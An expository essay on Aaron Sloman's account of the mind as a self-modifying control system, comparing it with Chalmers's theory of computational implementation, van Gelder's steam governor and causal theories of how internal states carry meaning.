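# Aaron Sloman on the mind as a control system and how its states carry meaning

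## Why Sloman described the mind as a control system and not as a computation

Aaron Sloman (born 1936) is a philosopher and artificial intelligence researcher. He studied mathematics and physics in Cape Town, wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis defending Kant's view of mathematical knowledge, and taught at Sussex for most of three decades before moving to the University of Birmingham in 1991. Computer vision researcher Max Clowes introduced him to AI in 1969. Sloman soon came to think that building working fragments of minds could help with problems that philosophers had failed to settle by argument.

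In two papers of the early 1990s, Sloman argued that a mind is a control system, like a thermostat or an autopilot but vastly more complicated. *The mind as a control system* (Sloman, 1993) came out of a 1992 Royal Institute of Philosophy conference and appeared the next year in *Philosophy and Cognitive Science*, edited by Hookway and Peterson (1993). Sloman called it a "position paper" and disclaimed any pretence to scholarly research. *Semantics in an intelligent control system* (Sloman, 1994) was for a joint meeting of the Royal Society and the British Academy on AI and the mind. In it he took the same picture further and asked what engineers and philosophers have in common when they speak of "semantic information", meaning information about something. In both papers he recommended a way of thinking about minds and sketched what might come of it, without reporting any experiments.

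### Studying minds as a designer would

In both papers, Sloman used what he called the design-based approach. A designer looks at something a mind can do, such as dropping one task when a more urgent one turns up, and asks how to build a system that does it. Then the designer asks what other designs would work and how the resulting systems would differ. This second step matters as much as the first because human minds are only one of many possible kinds. Sloman thought that without a theory of those kinds, psychologists and biologists could not even specify what they were trying to explain.

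He set this against the "intentional stance" of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which one predicts what a system will do by assuming that it is rational and working out what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires. In notes later added to the online edition of his first book, *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (Sloman 1978), Sloman explained the difference using insects and microbes. Their mechanisms serve functions, and nobody needs to assume that a microbe is rational to see this. A designer can therefore study microbes and people in the same way, whereas Dennett's method has to assume some rationality first.

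Much of what a designer specifies has nothing to do with wiring. A word processor contains paragraphs, lines and pages, and its processes include inserting a word, moving a sentence and renumbering footnotes. The computer's hardware contains no paragraphs, only circuits changing state. If a user adds a sentence on page three, the last line of that page may move to page four, and we can explain the move in terms of text and margins, whatever chip the program runs on. Computer scientists use the term "virtual machine" for a system of abstract objects and processes like this that runs on a lower-level machine. Whether paragraphs really cause anything, or only the circuits do, is disputed. Sloman thought that most of the interesting facts about minds are at the level of the virtual machine. He even called the difference between "connectionist" designs, which use networks of simple neuron-like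 units, and designs that manipulate symbols relatively minor.

Sloman's 1978 book treated the mind as a computational system. Around 1985 he wrote part of a sequel and then gave it up, chiefly, as he later explained, because he no longer thought that anyone had defined "computation" well enough. He developed this objection in the 1993 paper, where he concluded that the word covered two different notions and that neither picks out what is distinctive about a mind.

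### The argument against computation

One of the two is the technical notion of computation from mathematics. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, and a computation in this sense is whatever a Turing machine, or anything formally equivalent to one, can generate. Sloman's first premise is that this notion concerns only formal relations between states in a sequence. Each state must be related to the next as the rules specify, but the definition doesn't require that one state cause the next, or even that anything happen in time. *Computational Implementation* (2016), a philosophical study of how physical systems come to compute, starts from the same observation that Turing machines and similar machines are abstract entities, with no location in space or time and no part in causal interactions.

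His second premise is that computation in this sense is not necessary for a mind. Turing machines move in discrete steps between discrete states. Brains also contain voltages and chemical concentrations that vary smoothly, and some of what minds do may depend on that. This possibility is enough for Sloman's argument, because if a mind could run partly on continuous processes, then Turing-style computation is not essential to being a mind.

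The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that computation is not sufficient for a mind either. Suppose someone follows the rules of a Turing machine and writes out its successive states as formulae, one per line, on a sheet of paper. Each line follows from the previous one according to the rules, so the sheet meets the formal definition of computation. But a mind has to notice things, change its plans and act, which requires its states to causally affect one another and the world. The states written on the sheet have no such effects, and the formal definition doesn't require them.

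The everyday notion of computation, which people use when they ask what computation some part of the brain performs, does cover real processes, but Sloman objects that it covers too many. If it includes every process that transforms one state into another in some regular way, it may include everything, and calling the mind computational would then be uninformative.

Sloman was not attacking artificial intelligence. In *The emperor's real mind*, a long review of the physicist Roger Penrose's book against AI, Sloman (1992) distinguished eight versions of the "strong AI" thesis, which is roughly the claim that the right program is enough for a mind. He thought the extreme versions, which Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had attacked, were not worth attacking or defending. He started from the premise that intelligence is a matter of how a system produces its behaviour, whatever that behaviour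 is. He concluded that an intelligent system's architecture, the way it divides into interacting parts with different functions, explains more than any algorithm does.

### Defining a computation and running one

The argument works only if the two notions are the only candidates, but a computation that some physical machine is actually running is an obvious third. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a precise account of this third notion in 1993, the year Sloman's paper appeared, though his paper was not published in full until 2012, almost unchanged, as *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012). He was replying to Searle, who had said that on a suitable interpretation his wall was running the word processor WordStar, and to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that nearly any physical object runs nearly any simple program. His reply applies equally to Sloman's example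 of the sheet of paper.

Chalmers begins with a finite-state automaton, the simplest kind of abstract machine. It has lists of internal states, inputs and outputs, and a table of rules. A rule of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′) means that when the automaton is in state S and receives input I, it goes to state S′ and produces output O′. A physical system implements the automaton when some mapping f from the system's states, inputs and outputs to the automaton's meets the following condition for every rule. If the system is in a physical state s and receives an input i, where f(s) = S and f(i) = I, this must reliably cause it to enter a state s′ and produce an output o′, where f(s′) = S′ and f(o′) = O′.

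The important words are "every" and "reliably causes". Putnam took the physical states a rock passes through over some period, say from 12:00 to 12:10, and labelled them with the successive states of the automaton, so that the labels come out in the right order for those ten minutes. Chalmers objects that the rule must also hold for transitions that didn't occur, so that if the rock had been in the state labelled A, it would have gone on to the one labelled B. The sheet of formulae fails the same test, so it describes a computation without implementing one. If line three had been different, line four would still be the same, because the ink on one line has no effect on the ink on the next.

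A clever enough labelling can sometimes get round this for very simple automata, and Chalmers admits that Putnam's argument can be repaired for automata without inputs. He therefore moves to combinatorial-state automata, whose overall state is a list of components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. With 1,000 components and ten possible values for each, there are 10^1000 possible overall states, and the machine must have a reliable transition from each of them. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy all these constraints at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). In a later paper on the same problem, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers judged that Putnam's argument fails but that it had exposed how badly the subject needed a theory of implementation.

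Running a computation therefore involves causal structure, but Chalmers needs another step to show that the right computation is enough for a mind. He calls a property an organisational invariant if a system keeps it through any change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among its parts. Flying is not an organisational invariant, because an aeroplane on the ground could keep all its internal causal patterns without flying. Chalmers argues that most mental properties are organisational invariants, except those, such as knowledge, that depend partly on things outside the system. Many philosophers reject this step, but Sloman could not consistently do so, because he thought it mattered little what a mind's parts are made of.

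Chalmers also answers the charge that it is empty to call the mind a computation. He accepts that every physical system implements some computation, if only the trivial one with a single state, and that digestion implements one too. But that computation isn't what makes a stomach digest, since a desktop computer could implement it without digesting anything. The claim about minds is that anything running certain computations has a mind, which may be false but isn't empty.

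### How much of the contrast survives

Chalmers therefore has the stronger argument about whether computation is sufficient for a mind. Sloman was right that an abstract computation is not enough, but hardly anyone who called the mind computational had meant that a list of formulae could think. He seems to have moved most of the way to Chalmers's view. In *Beyond Turing Equivalence*, Sloman (1996) still complained that many computations are "simply abstract structures" and not even processes, so he proposed combining the notion of computation with that of a machine. A computation together with a machine that runs it is very nearly what Chalmers means by an implementation.

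The point about continuous processes holds up better. Chalmers first proposes widening the formalism, either by letting the components take real-number values or by replacing the step-by-step rules with differential equations. He says that whether the result still counts as computation is "largely a terminological matter". This risks supporting Sloman's other complaint, that the word can be stretched to fit anything. Chalmers's second, stronger reply is that a discrete system can approximate a continuous one as closely as anyone likes. Noise in a brain would swamp the tenth decimal place of any quantity in it, so thinking can't depend on such precision. If so, a discrete machine could do whatever matters in a continuous mind. But it doesn't follow that the continuous mind is itself a discrete computation, and Sloman had denied only that it must be one.

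In Chalmers's account, a computation is "simply an abstract specification of causal organization". Calling two such organisations computations doesn't explain why one amounts to a mind and the other to a payroll program. The explanation depends on what their parts are and how those parts affect one another. Chalmers can exclude rocks and walls only by requiring many separate components in causal interaction, which is how Sloman already described a mind.

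Marcin Miłkowski, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, goes further. He argues that Chalmers's preferred model is too limited for the computational theories that cognitive scientists use, and that a better abstract model would not solve the problem, because the models of computability theory leave out the causal structure of physical computers. Sloman made a similar case from history in his chapter *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence* (2002), which traces computers to two older kinds of machine, those that automated physical processes and those that performed abstract operations such as numerical calculation. On this account, computers developed from control machinery as much as from calculating machines, and AI can use them without relying much on Turing's mathematics.

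### What a control system is, and what could count against the idea

Sloman defined a control system as a mechanism that interacts with a changing environment in ways that depend on its own internal state, the state of the environment, and the history of their past interactions. Because this definition requires causal interaction, a sheet of formulae does not qualify. The processes involved can be discrete or continuous, and some of the mechanisms inside a control system may well compute.

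The idea was old, and Sloman acknowledged his debt to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose *Cybernetics* (1948) treated both animals and machines as systems that steer themselves by feedback. An anti-aircraft gun and a hand reaching for a pencil both measure their error and use it to correct the next movement. Sloman kept this loop between system and environment. He added that a mind is a self-modifying control system, which changes its own organisation as it runs and which equations relating a fixed set of measured quantities describe poorly.

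Sloman rejected the everyday notion of computation as too broad, but the same objection applies to his own definition of a control system. Read literally, it covers a stone lying in the sun, because the stone warms at a rate that depends on its present temperature and the air around it, and its present temperature depends on how long it has been there. Sloman's best defence is that the definition is only a starting point, and that the substance lies in the differences between kinds of control system. That seems fair, but Chalmers can say the same about kinds of computation, so breadth gives no reason to prefer either term.

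Sloman wrote that no one could prove or refute the thesis that the mind is a control system; it defines an approach to the study of mind. Readers who accept Karl Popper's rule that a scientific claim must be open to refutation may see this as admitting that the thesis is unscientific. Sloman had already addressed that objection in the second chapter of his 1978 book, which argues that a core part of science is explaining how things are possible, and that such explanations can be good science even when no observation could falsify them. The philosopher Stephen Stich and Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, criticised that chapter in their reviews of the book, and Sloman was still answering them in 2014.

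The defence is sound but limited. An explanation of how a creature could recognise a face, or want two incompatible things at once, does not fail because some creature does it differently. But it can fail if someone builds the proposed design and it doesn't produce the ability, or if it is so loose that it would equally explain abilities nothing has. Sloman also asked that a good theory systematically generate concepts of possible mental states, and people can check whether those concepts capture distinctions that psychologists had missed or blurred.

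These tests are of particular designs and concepts, though, and bear only indirectly on the general thesis. One failed design would not count against it. A successful one would give it little support, because Chalmers could describe the same machine as a combinatorial-state automaton and credit the success to computation. Evidence for preferring Sloman's description would have to show that people who think in terms of control ask better questions, such as how a state affects the states around it, or what keeps a process going and what stops it.

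## Many interacting states and the architecture that connects them

We can ask how one mental state affects another only if a mind is in many states at once. Physicists and engineers often instead represent the whole system at any moment as a single point in a space with one dimension for each quantity that can vary. Equations determine how the point moves as the system changes. Sloman called this an "atomic" conception of state. In his 1993 paper he contrasted it with a "molecular" conception, in which the total state consists of many substates that coexist, change separately and affect one another. The number of substates, their internal structure and the links between them can all change over time.

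### A thermostat, described both ways

Suppose a thermostat reads 17 degrees and someone has set it to 20. (All the numbers in this example are merely illustrative.) On the atomic conception, the thermostat's state is the point (17, 20), and an equation describes how the point moves. If it is 5 degrees outside, the heater adds 4 degrees an hour, and the room loses 0.2 degrees an hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, then while the heater is on the temperature T obeys

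dT/dt = 4 − 0.2(T − 5).

At 17 degrees the room is warming by 1.6 degrees an hour, and it reaches 20 in a little under two and a half hours. The atomic description works well for a device this simple.

In the molecular description, the two numbers play different roles. The reading is a belief-like state, which is fairly passive and changes because the room changes. The setting is a desire-like state, which starts, sustains and stops the heating. If someone opens a window, the reading falls to 15 and the setting stays at 20. If someone turns the setting down to 16 instead, the heater goes off, although the reading is still 17. Sloman added "-like" because he wasn't claiming that thermostats believe or want anything. He was looking for the simplest case in which these two roles are distinct.

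*In Defense of Representation* (2000), by the psychologist Arthur Markman and the philosopher Eric Dietrich, makes nearly the same division, between a system's "information states" and its "goal states". The thermostat is one of their examples too. They point out that a thermostat with a match held under it will behave as though the room were hot even when the room is below freezing. Its reading can therefore be wrong about the room in a way that its setting can't, though the setting can be foolish or wasteful.

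### From one loop to many

Suppose the building also has a dehumidifier, with a sensor reading 70 per cent and a setting of 50. The building now has two loops, each with its own belief-like and desire-like state. They already interact a little, because heating the air lowers its relative humidity.

The loops can also share parts. If the temperature sensor also serves a frost alarm, one belief-like state has effects in two places. If the heater and the dehumidifier share a fan, one loop may require it to run fast while the other requires it to run slowly. Neither loop alone determines the fan's speed, so the designer has to add a way to settle conflicts, such as a rule that heating comes first on cold nights.

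Another sensor could monitor the system itself. It might record that the heater has switched on twelve times in the past hour, or that the fan has received contradictory signals since six o'clock. These records are belief-like states too, but they are about the system's own workings.

A final addition lets the system change its own settings. Switching on twelve times an hour wears out a heater, so a higher-level loop moves the switching points apart, and the heater now comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21. This loop has its own desire-like state, a limit on the number of starts per hour, and it acts by changing another desire-like state.

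Sloman thought that a mind contains many such loops, along with kinds of substate that no thermostat has. An imagination-like state is structured like a belief-like one, but the environment doesn't keep it up to date and the system doesn't act on it as a fact. Someone can picture the sofa by the window while looking at it by the door. A plan-like state controls a sequence of actions, sometimes after lying idle for days, and may include alternatives in case a step fails. For example, the plan might be to empty the bookcase, move it, then push the sofa across, and to ring a neighbour if the sofa is too heavy.

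Control states also differ in how long they last and how much they affect. In Sloman's hierarchy, personality is near the top, attitudes are below it, and momentary desires are near the bottom. An attitude such as a man's love for his sister affects his actions indirectly, by producing more specific states. When she falls ill, his love produces a wish to help her, which produces an intention to visit on Saturday. On Saturday, that intention produces a desire to catch the ten o'clock bus. If he misses the bus, that desire lapses, but the intention remains and produces another desire, perhaps to find a taxi.

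A sceptic could reply that "love" is just our name for the pattern in what he does, not a further state that causes it. Sloman's definition of a substate helps decide this. If the love is a substate, it must be able to change while his other states stay the same, and the change must affect which wishes he forms later. This claim about how he works is hard to check from outside, because many different internal arrangements could produce the same visits.

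### Grief and the control of attention

Sloman used grief as an example of what such an architecture could explain. A woman whose child has died goes back to work and tries to read a report. She decides to concentrate, but a minute later she finds herself thinking about the child again. Sloman described this as a partial loss of control of attention. She can still answer the telephone and find her place on the page, but thoughts of the child keep displacing what she has chosen to think about.

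This requires several of the parts described above. Her attachment to the child is a long-lasting state high in the hierarchy, and over the years it has spread into her memories, habits and plans, so almost anything can set it off. Thoughts must compete for her attention, because she can't think carefully about everything at once. She also needs some ability to monitor and redirect her own thinking. A system that never had control of its attention can't partly lose it, so neither a thermostat nor an animal that can't direct its own thoughts can grieve in this sense.

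In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) contrasted definitions of emotion based on facial expressions, physiological measurements or felt bodily changes with deeper theories that link emotions to mechanisms in an information-processing architecture. He conceded that these mechanisms are not easy to observe. But his approach explains how someone can still be grieving when her pulse is normal and she is laughing at a joke, because the architecture that would let the grief interrupt her is still in place.

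Loss of control is less clearly essential to grief. Some mourners don't try to think about anything else, so nothing overrides their decisions. Sloman can answer that grief is a disposition, and that these mourners would find it hard to concentrate if they tried. That seems right for most cases, but it makes loss of control a typical effect of grief, which is then defined more by the attachment and the bereavement than by the interruptions.

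### Why equations might not be enough

The state of the building with its many loops could still be represented as a point in a space, though the space would have many more dimensions. Even when the system changes its own settings, it only moves the point along dimensions the designer provided. Sloman's objection to differential equations and dynamical systems theory applies when a system creates new parts.

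Most people who hear the sentence "The old man the boats" first group "the old man" together as a phrase about a person. When they hear "the boats", they have to regroup the words so that "the old" are the people and "man" is a verb. Linguists draw such groupings as a parse tree, a diagram that branches from the whole sentence down to its words. The tree gains and loses branches as the listener interprets the sentence, and a longer sentence needs a larger tree, so it isn't obvious which fixed list of quantities could describe this process. A child's mind changes in a similar way over years. When a child learns to ask whether she ought to do what she wants, her mind gains a new part that affects the old ones, not just a new value for an existing quantity.

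Sloman's claim was about usefulness, and it fails as an argument about what mathematics can represent. We could reserve enough dimensions in advance for the largest tree anyone will ever build, or assign every possible tree its own point in a fixed space. A computer has a fixed number of memory cells, and their state at any moment is a single point in a very large space, however many paragraphs the user adds to a document. A list of a billion memory cells is a complete description of the machine, but to explain what a word processor does, we still have to mention its paragraphs, which users add and delete.

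Dynamical theorists have an answer at this higher level. They have shown how to represent structures such as trees as points in a space, with similar structures near one another, so that the system can process them further. The distances between points then help determine what the system does, which makes it useful to describe the system as moving through the space. The dispute is therefore about which mental processes work this way, and no general argument can settle that.

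Some of the evidence favours structures with separate parts. Markman and Dietrich discuss a model of word meaning that places each word in a space of some 300 dimensions, based on the words it appears with in encyclopedia articles. By choosing the nearest word, the model did about as well as a non-native speaker of English on a standard synonym test. But Markman and Dietrich argue that it would have difficulty with opposites. "Up" and "down" are close in meaning but differ in one respect, which a single number for the distance between them doesn't identify. Picking the most distant word doesn't help either, because it yields something unrelated, like "giraffe". To find an opposite, a system needs access to the separate parts of a word's meaning. This counts against models that can only measure overall distance, but not against neural networks in general, since networks with richer internal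 processing now handle opposites easily.

Dynamical theorists have pressed their case hardest on infant development. In a 1987 experiment that Markman and Dietrich describe, the psychologist Renée Baillargeon showed infants a toy car rolling down a ramp, behind a screen and out the other side, until they lost interest. She then placed a block either behind the track or on it, lowered the screen, and let the car roll through as before. The infants looked longer when the block was on the track and should have stopped the car. One explanation is that they had stored a structured description of the scene, in which "on the track" differs from "behind the track". Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who take the dynamical approach to development, thought this credited infants with too much. They asked why infants who could form such descriptions needed so many repetitions first, and why infants in other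 tasks behave as if hidden objects had ceased to exist. They proposed that the infants were responding to regularities picked up by their visual systems. If they are right, some of what looks like structure in a child's mind may not be there, though Sloman's point would still hold for older children, who can say where the block was.

### The steam governor

Like Sloman, the philosopher Tim van Gelder thought we could learn about minds from control devices. In 1995 he used one to argue that cognition may need no representations. His example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed steady. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

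If ω is the speed of the engine and θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, then

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt),

where n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r measures friction at the hinges. The three terms stand for the outward swing, the pull of gravity and the drag of the hinges. When the arms have settled at an angle, nothing is changing, and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees if the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees if it turns 60 times.

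Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it, and starts again. Watt's governor does the same job without these steps. Van Gelder thought it misleading to say that the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed. He pointed out that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. He also argued that the angle doesn't properly match the speed, because the arms take time to move and so lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing.

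The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replies that the engineers' explanation relies on the idea of representation even if they never use the word. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added arms that turn the speed into an angle, and the angle moves the valve. The angle therefore stands in for the speed, and the valve mechanism uses it for that reason. The arms lag behind changes in speed, so the angle is slightly inaccurate, but it can still represent the speed, just as a thermometer that takes a minute to settle still measures temperature.

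Van Gelder's deepest reason was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, and he thought this relationship was too subtle for the notion of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no conflict, because one thing can stand in for another while helping to change it. The thermostat supports his view, since its reading affects the heater, the heater affects the room and the room affects the reading, yet people readily say that the reading is about the room.

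Markman and Dietrich try to identify what both sides already accept. They define a "mediating state" as an internal state carrying information that a system uses to pursue its goals. This requires four conditions: the system has changing internal states, including goal states; its environment changes; information flows in both directions between the system and its environment; and internal processes use that information to satisfy the system's goals. The last condition excludes sunburn, because it carries information about time spent in the sun but the body doesn't use that information to achieve anything. The governor meets the conditions because a goal may be implicit in how a system is built.

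In Sloman's terms, the governor has a belief-like state, the angle of its arms, but no separate desire-like state. The speed it maintains depends on the gearing, the length of the arms and the linkage to the valve, and no part of it corresponds to the dial on a thermostat. That makes it a poor model for a mind, in which desires can change while beliefs stay the same. The governor also keeps no record of its past. Markman and Dietrich accept that some mediating states are just as brief, including those that control how strongly a sea slug withdraws its gill, but they argue that any system that learns needs lasting states. In neural networks, the connection strengths are such states.

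Van Gelder therefore loses the argument about the governor, but only narrowly, because a mediating state is a very modest kind of representation and Markman and Dietrich offer no theory of what such a state means. Van Gelder and his co-editor Robert Port wrote that dynamical models "allow plenty of room for representation". Van Gelder mainly opposed the idea that thinking consists of step-by-step operations on static symbols, a view Sloman didn't hold either.

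A dynamical theorist could adopt much of Sloman's hierarchy. The equation for the governor's arms treats the engine's speed as fixed, although a second equation must let it vary. *Static-dynamic hybridity in dynamical models of cognition* (2022) identifies this mixture of static and changing quantities as a common strategy in such models. A theorist could similarly model personality as a quantity that stays nearly constant while desires change quickly. The hierarchy alone is therefore no argument against dynamical systems theory, and Sloman's case against it depends instead on minds building new structures.

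### Does architecture dominate mechanism?

Sloman conjectured that "architecture dominates mechanism", meaning that the connections among a mind's substates explain more of what it does than the material the substates are made of. If two systems are divided into the same parts, and those parts do the same jobs and affect one another in the same ways, the systems should have similar minds even if one uses neurons and the other uses symbols in a computer.

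Sloman required the mechanisms to be fast enough to respond to events in time, for example to catch a falling cup. They must also allow enough structural variability to build and rebuild things like parse trees, and enough functional differentiation for different parts to do different jobs. He left open the possibility that the chemistry of the brain is indispensable.

These conditions are sensible, but they could protect the conjecture from any counterevidence. If someone replaced one mechanism with another and the resulting mind was very different, a defender could always say that the new mechanism lacked the necessary speed or variability. To rule this out, we would need to know beforehand how much of each is enough, and then build the same architecture twice from different materials.

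Alcohol is a harder case. A few drinks change a person's mood, judgement and self-control, apparently without adding or removing any part of the mind. Sloman could say that alcohol changes how strongly the parts affect one another, and that this counts as a change of architecture. Perhaps it does, but then the architecture includes a lot of detail that a diagram of boxes and arrows would leave out, and studying the chemistry may be the easiest way to discover it.

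A weaker version of the conjecture, which is easier to defend, is that designers should start with the architecture. In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (Sloman, 1996), Sloman called the overall architecture the most important design choice for a complete agent, and said that questions about mechanisms, forms of representation and inference are best tackled within it. An engineer who perfects a vision system without knowing what the rest of the robot will use it for may well solve the wrong problem. But this advice could be good even if mechanisms turned out to matter as much as architecture.

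### H-CogAff

Sloman's proposal for a human-like architecture became H-CogAff, the human version of a general scheme named after his Cognition and Affect project at Birmingham. It has three main layers. Reactive mechanisms respond to what is happening without considering alternatives, as when someone jumps at a loud bang. Deliberative mechanisms consider what might happen and compare possible actions. Meta-management mechanisms monitor and redirect the system's other processes, including deliberation. The architecture also has fast "alarm" mechanisms that can interrupt the rest.

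The layers run concurrently and interact, much as the loops in the building do. Sloman proposed this in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008) to replace the cycle of perceiving, deciding and acting used in many AI designs. Having concurrent layers lets H-CogAff distinguish emotions that everyday language groups together. Being startled requires only the reactive layer and an alarm. Dreading tomorrow's operation also requires a deliberative layer that can represent tomorrow. The bereaved woman's struggle to concentrate requires meta-management, because she is partly losing it.

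In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002), Sloman argued that we tacitly assume some architecture when we use ordinary mental concepts, and that each concept tends to cover a cluster of different things. On this view, "Do insects have emotions?" has no single answer, because an insect's architecture may allow it to be startled but not to grieve.

H-CogAff makes the ideas of the early 1990s more definite, but it remains largely a specification. Calling a layer "deliberative" specifies what it must do but not how anything could do it. Sloman knew that this gap needed filling. *The Architecture of Brain and Mind*, a British research proposal that he moderated in about 2004, aimed to combine low-level neuronal processes with high-level cognitive behaviour in a working robot. The inclusion of neuronal processes suggests that he thought mechanisms mattered.

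### Chemistry, geometry and neural networks

From about 2011 Sloman focused more on mechanisms. In his Meta-Morphogenesis project, he asked how evolution had got from simple chemistry to minds that can do mathematics, and which new kinds of information processing had appeared along the way. Chemistry interested him because it combines continuous changes, as when molecules move and fold, with discrete ones, as when bonds form or break. He suspected that brains might use this combination in ways that digital computers and current models of neurons don't capture.

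His main evidence was geometry, the subject of his doctoral thesis half a century earlier. If the top corner of a triangle starts directly above some point on the base and slides straight up, the angle at that corner gets smaller. Most people can see that it must, without measuring lots of triangles, and people made discoveries of this kind long before anyone had formal logic. Sloman argued that neural networks which learn by collecting statistics can't explain this ability, because statistics can show that something is very probable but not that it is necessary.

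Sloman's argument is no longer tenable as a claim about what neural networks can achieve, because systems built on them now prove new theorems. A system can find a proof by entirely statistical means and the theorem is still necessary, since its necessity depends on whether each step follows. The argument is stronger as a claim about people. Ancient geometers could see that something had to be true without having formal proofs to check, and a machine that succeeds by writing formal proofs doesn't explain what was going on in their heads.

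This later work raises doubts about the conjecture but does not contradict it. In 1993 Sloman allowed that the chemistry of the brain might be an exception. If his later suspicion is correct, the exception covers one of the abilities he most wanted to explain, and the choice of mechanism matters much more than the conjecture suggests. His earlier dismissal of the difference between connectionist and symbolic designs is compatible with his later criticism of neural networks, because he came to doubt that either design, as it stood, could explain how people see that a geometrical truth must hold.

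## How a control state can be about something

Many states in Sloman's architecture carry semantic information. A plan to move the sofa, for example, is about the sofa. Sloman wanted to explain what a state must do, and how it must relate to the world, to be about something.

### Pattern, content and role

Syntactic information depends only on pattern. We can measure it by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce the pattern. A thousand zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a thousand random digits have high complexity because any program that prints them must be about as long as the list. A railway timetable falls between the two, yet travellers can learn from it when their trains leave and can learn nothing from the random digits. Complexity therefore doesn't measure how much we can learn about the world from a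 pattern.

Sloman also separated a structure's semantics, or what it refers to, from its pragmatic role, or what it does in the system. Suppose a household robot contains a structure meaning that the door is shut. The robot could store it as a fact, adopt it as a goal, or treat it as a question and go to look. *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (Sloman, 1985) describes how a program can use one instruction to store the structure, another to look it up, and another to try to make it true, without changing its form or content. Machine codes usually lacked this flexibility because their direct commands contained no statement that a program could also store or query. AI planning programs already had it in a simple form.

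What a state represents also depends on how the system uses it. Suppose a chess program records that a queen is on row 3, column 5. The row and column numbers add up to 8 on every square of one diagonal through the queen, and the row minus the column is −2 on every square of the other. If an enemy piece stands on row 6, column 2, the program can add 6 and 2, get 8, and conclude that the piece is on one of the queen's diagonals. Used this way, the two stored numbers represent both of the queen's diagonals as well as her row and column.

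But the program has all four facts only if its other parts can use them. If it can compare rows and columns but can't add or subtract, only a human reader can work out the diagonals. Adding a routine for sums and differences would give the same two numbers more content without changing their pattern. Another program might store 8 and −2 instead and work out the row and column from those, so it would hold the same information about the queen in a different pattern.

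Sloman did not reduce meaning to functional role. If an electrician moves a thermostat from a bedroom to a greenhouse, its reading is now about the greenhouse, although nothing inside it has changed. To explain how much a system's internal structures can contribute to meaning, Sloman compared them to the axioms of geometry. The axioms leave open what points and lines are, but they exclude anything that doesn't behave as they require. Similarly, a system that uses its structures to guide its actions and predict the results can work properly only in environments where those predictions generally come true. This limits what the structures could be about, though usually more than one possibility remains.

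### When does information control a system?

Clouds and stones also respond to conditions, so Sloman needed a way to distinguish control by information from ordinary causation. His rough test is whether a system selects among actions it represents before carrying them out. The standard form of this selection is "if condition then action 1 else action 2".

A cloud may produce rain in warm air and snow in cold air, but it fails this test because it contains no representation of raining or snowing before either happens. A billing program that prints a reminder if an account is overdue and a receipt otherwise passes the test, because the instructions for both are in memory before the program checks the account.

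The thermostat is harder to classify. In a simple mechanical one, a metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes an electrical contact. Someone chose the setting in advance, but it specifies a temperature, and no part of the device specifies the action of heating. It therefore passes only in a very thin sense, if at all, while a digital thermostat that runs a program passes easily, even if the two keep the room equally warm. Sloman could accept this result because he didn't judge systems by their behaviour alone. In 1985 he described understanding as a cluster of abilities and thought it pointless to ask which of them are necessary for "real" understanding, so he wasn't looking for a sharp boundary either.

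Sloman meant the test to apply also to neural networks, which needn't contain written instructions. For example, the connection strengths in a network that steers a car let it produce one pattern of output for turning left and another for turning right, and its input determines which one it produces. It isn't obvious that the network represents both actions beforehand, since the same connections contribute to both. It's clearer that it does if it first activates several possible actions, which then compete until one wins.

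A critic might also object that the test is circular, because it is meant to help explain how states can carry information about things but relies on the idea of representing an action. Sloman's 1985 paper contains ideas that one could use to reply.

### Meaning without translation

That paper starts from what Sloman called the semantic linkage problem. A program might interpret an English sentence by translating it into an internal code, but then it has to understand the code. If understanding always required translation, it would need another code to understand that one, and so on without end. Some symbols must therefore have meaning for the system without translation. Sloman looked for them inside the computer, where a simple causal link can connect a symbol to what it refers to.

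Sloman proposed that a symbol S refers to an object O, for a system U, if S makes U's activities involve or relate to O. For example, the address 250 refers to a particular memory location because instructions containing it cause the machine to read or change what is there. S denotes an action A if S makes U do A. S means that P is the case if, in certain contexts, S causes U to do certain things only if P is the case. In the billing program, the expression "balance is below zero" causes the program to print a reminder only if the stored balance is negative.

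These definitions remove the circularity. To represent an action in advance, a system needs only to contain a structure that would make it perform the action if activated. We can check this by looking at causes and effects, without already knowing what the structure represents. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, avoids circularity in much the same way. In *Interaction and Representation*, he supposes that a system has a list of pointers to the subsystems it could activate next. A pointer leads to a subsystem much as an address leads to a memory location, so the system can choose among possible interactions without first representing them.

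On their own, though, the causal definitions include too much. Pressing a doorbell makes the bell ring, but we wouldn't normally say that the button denotes ringing. Even the cloud might meet them, because a speck of dust that starts an ice crystal helps to make it snow. Sloman's other conditions exclude such cases. He took symbols to be structures that a system can store, search for, compare and combine according to rules. A cloud doesn't store specks of dust and select one to make it snow. The parts of an instruction can also vary separately, so a robot can carry out the same action on a different object or at a different time. The causal definitions therefore depend on the rest of the list, and the list has no exact cut-off.

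### Truth and false alarms

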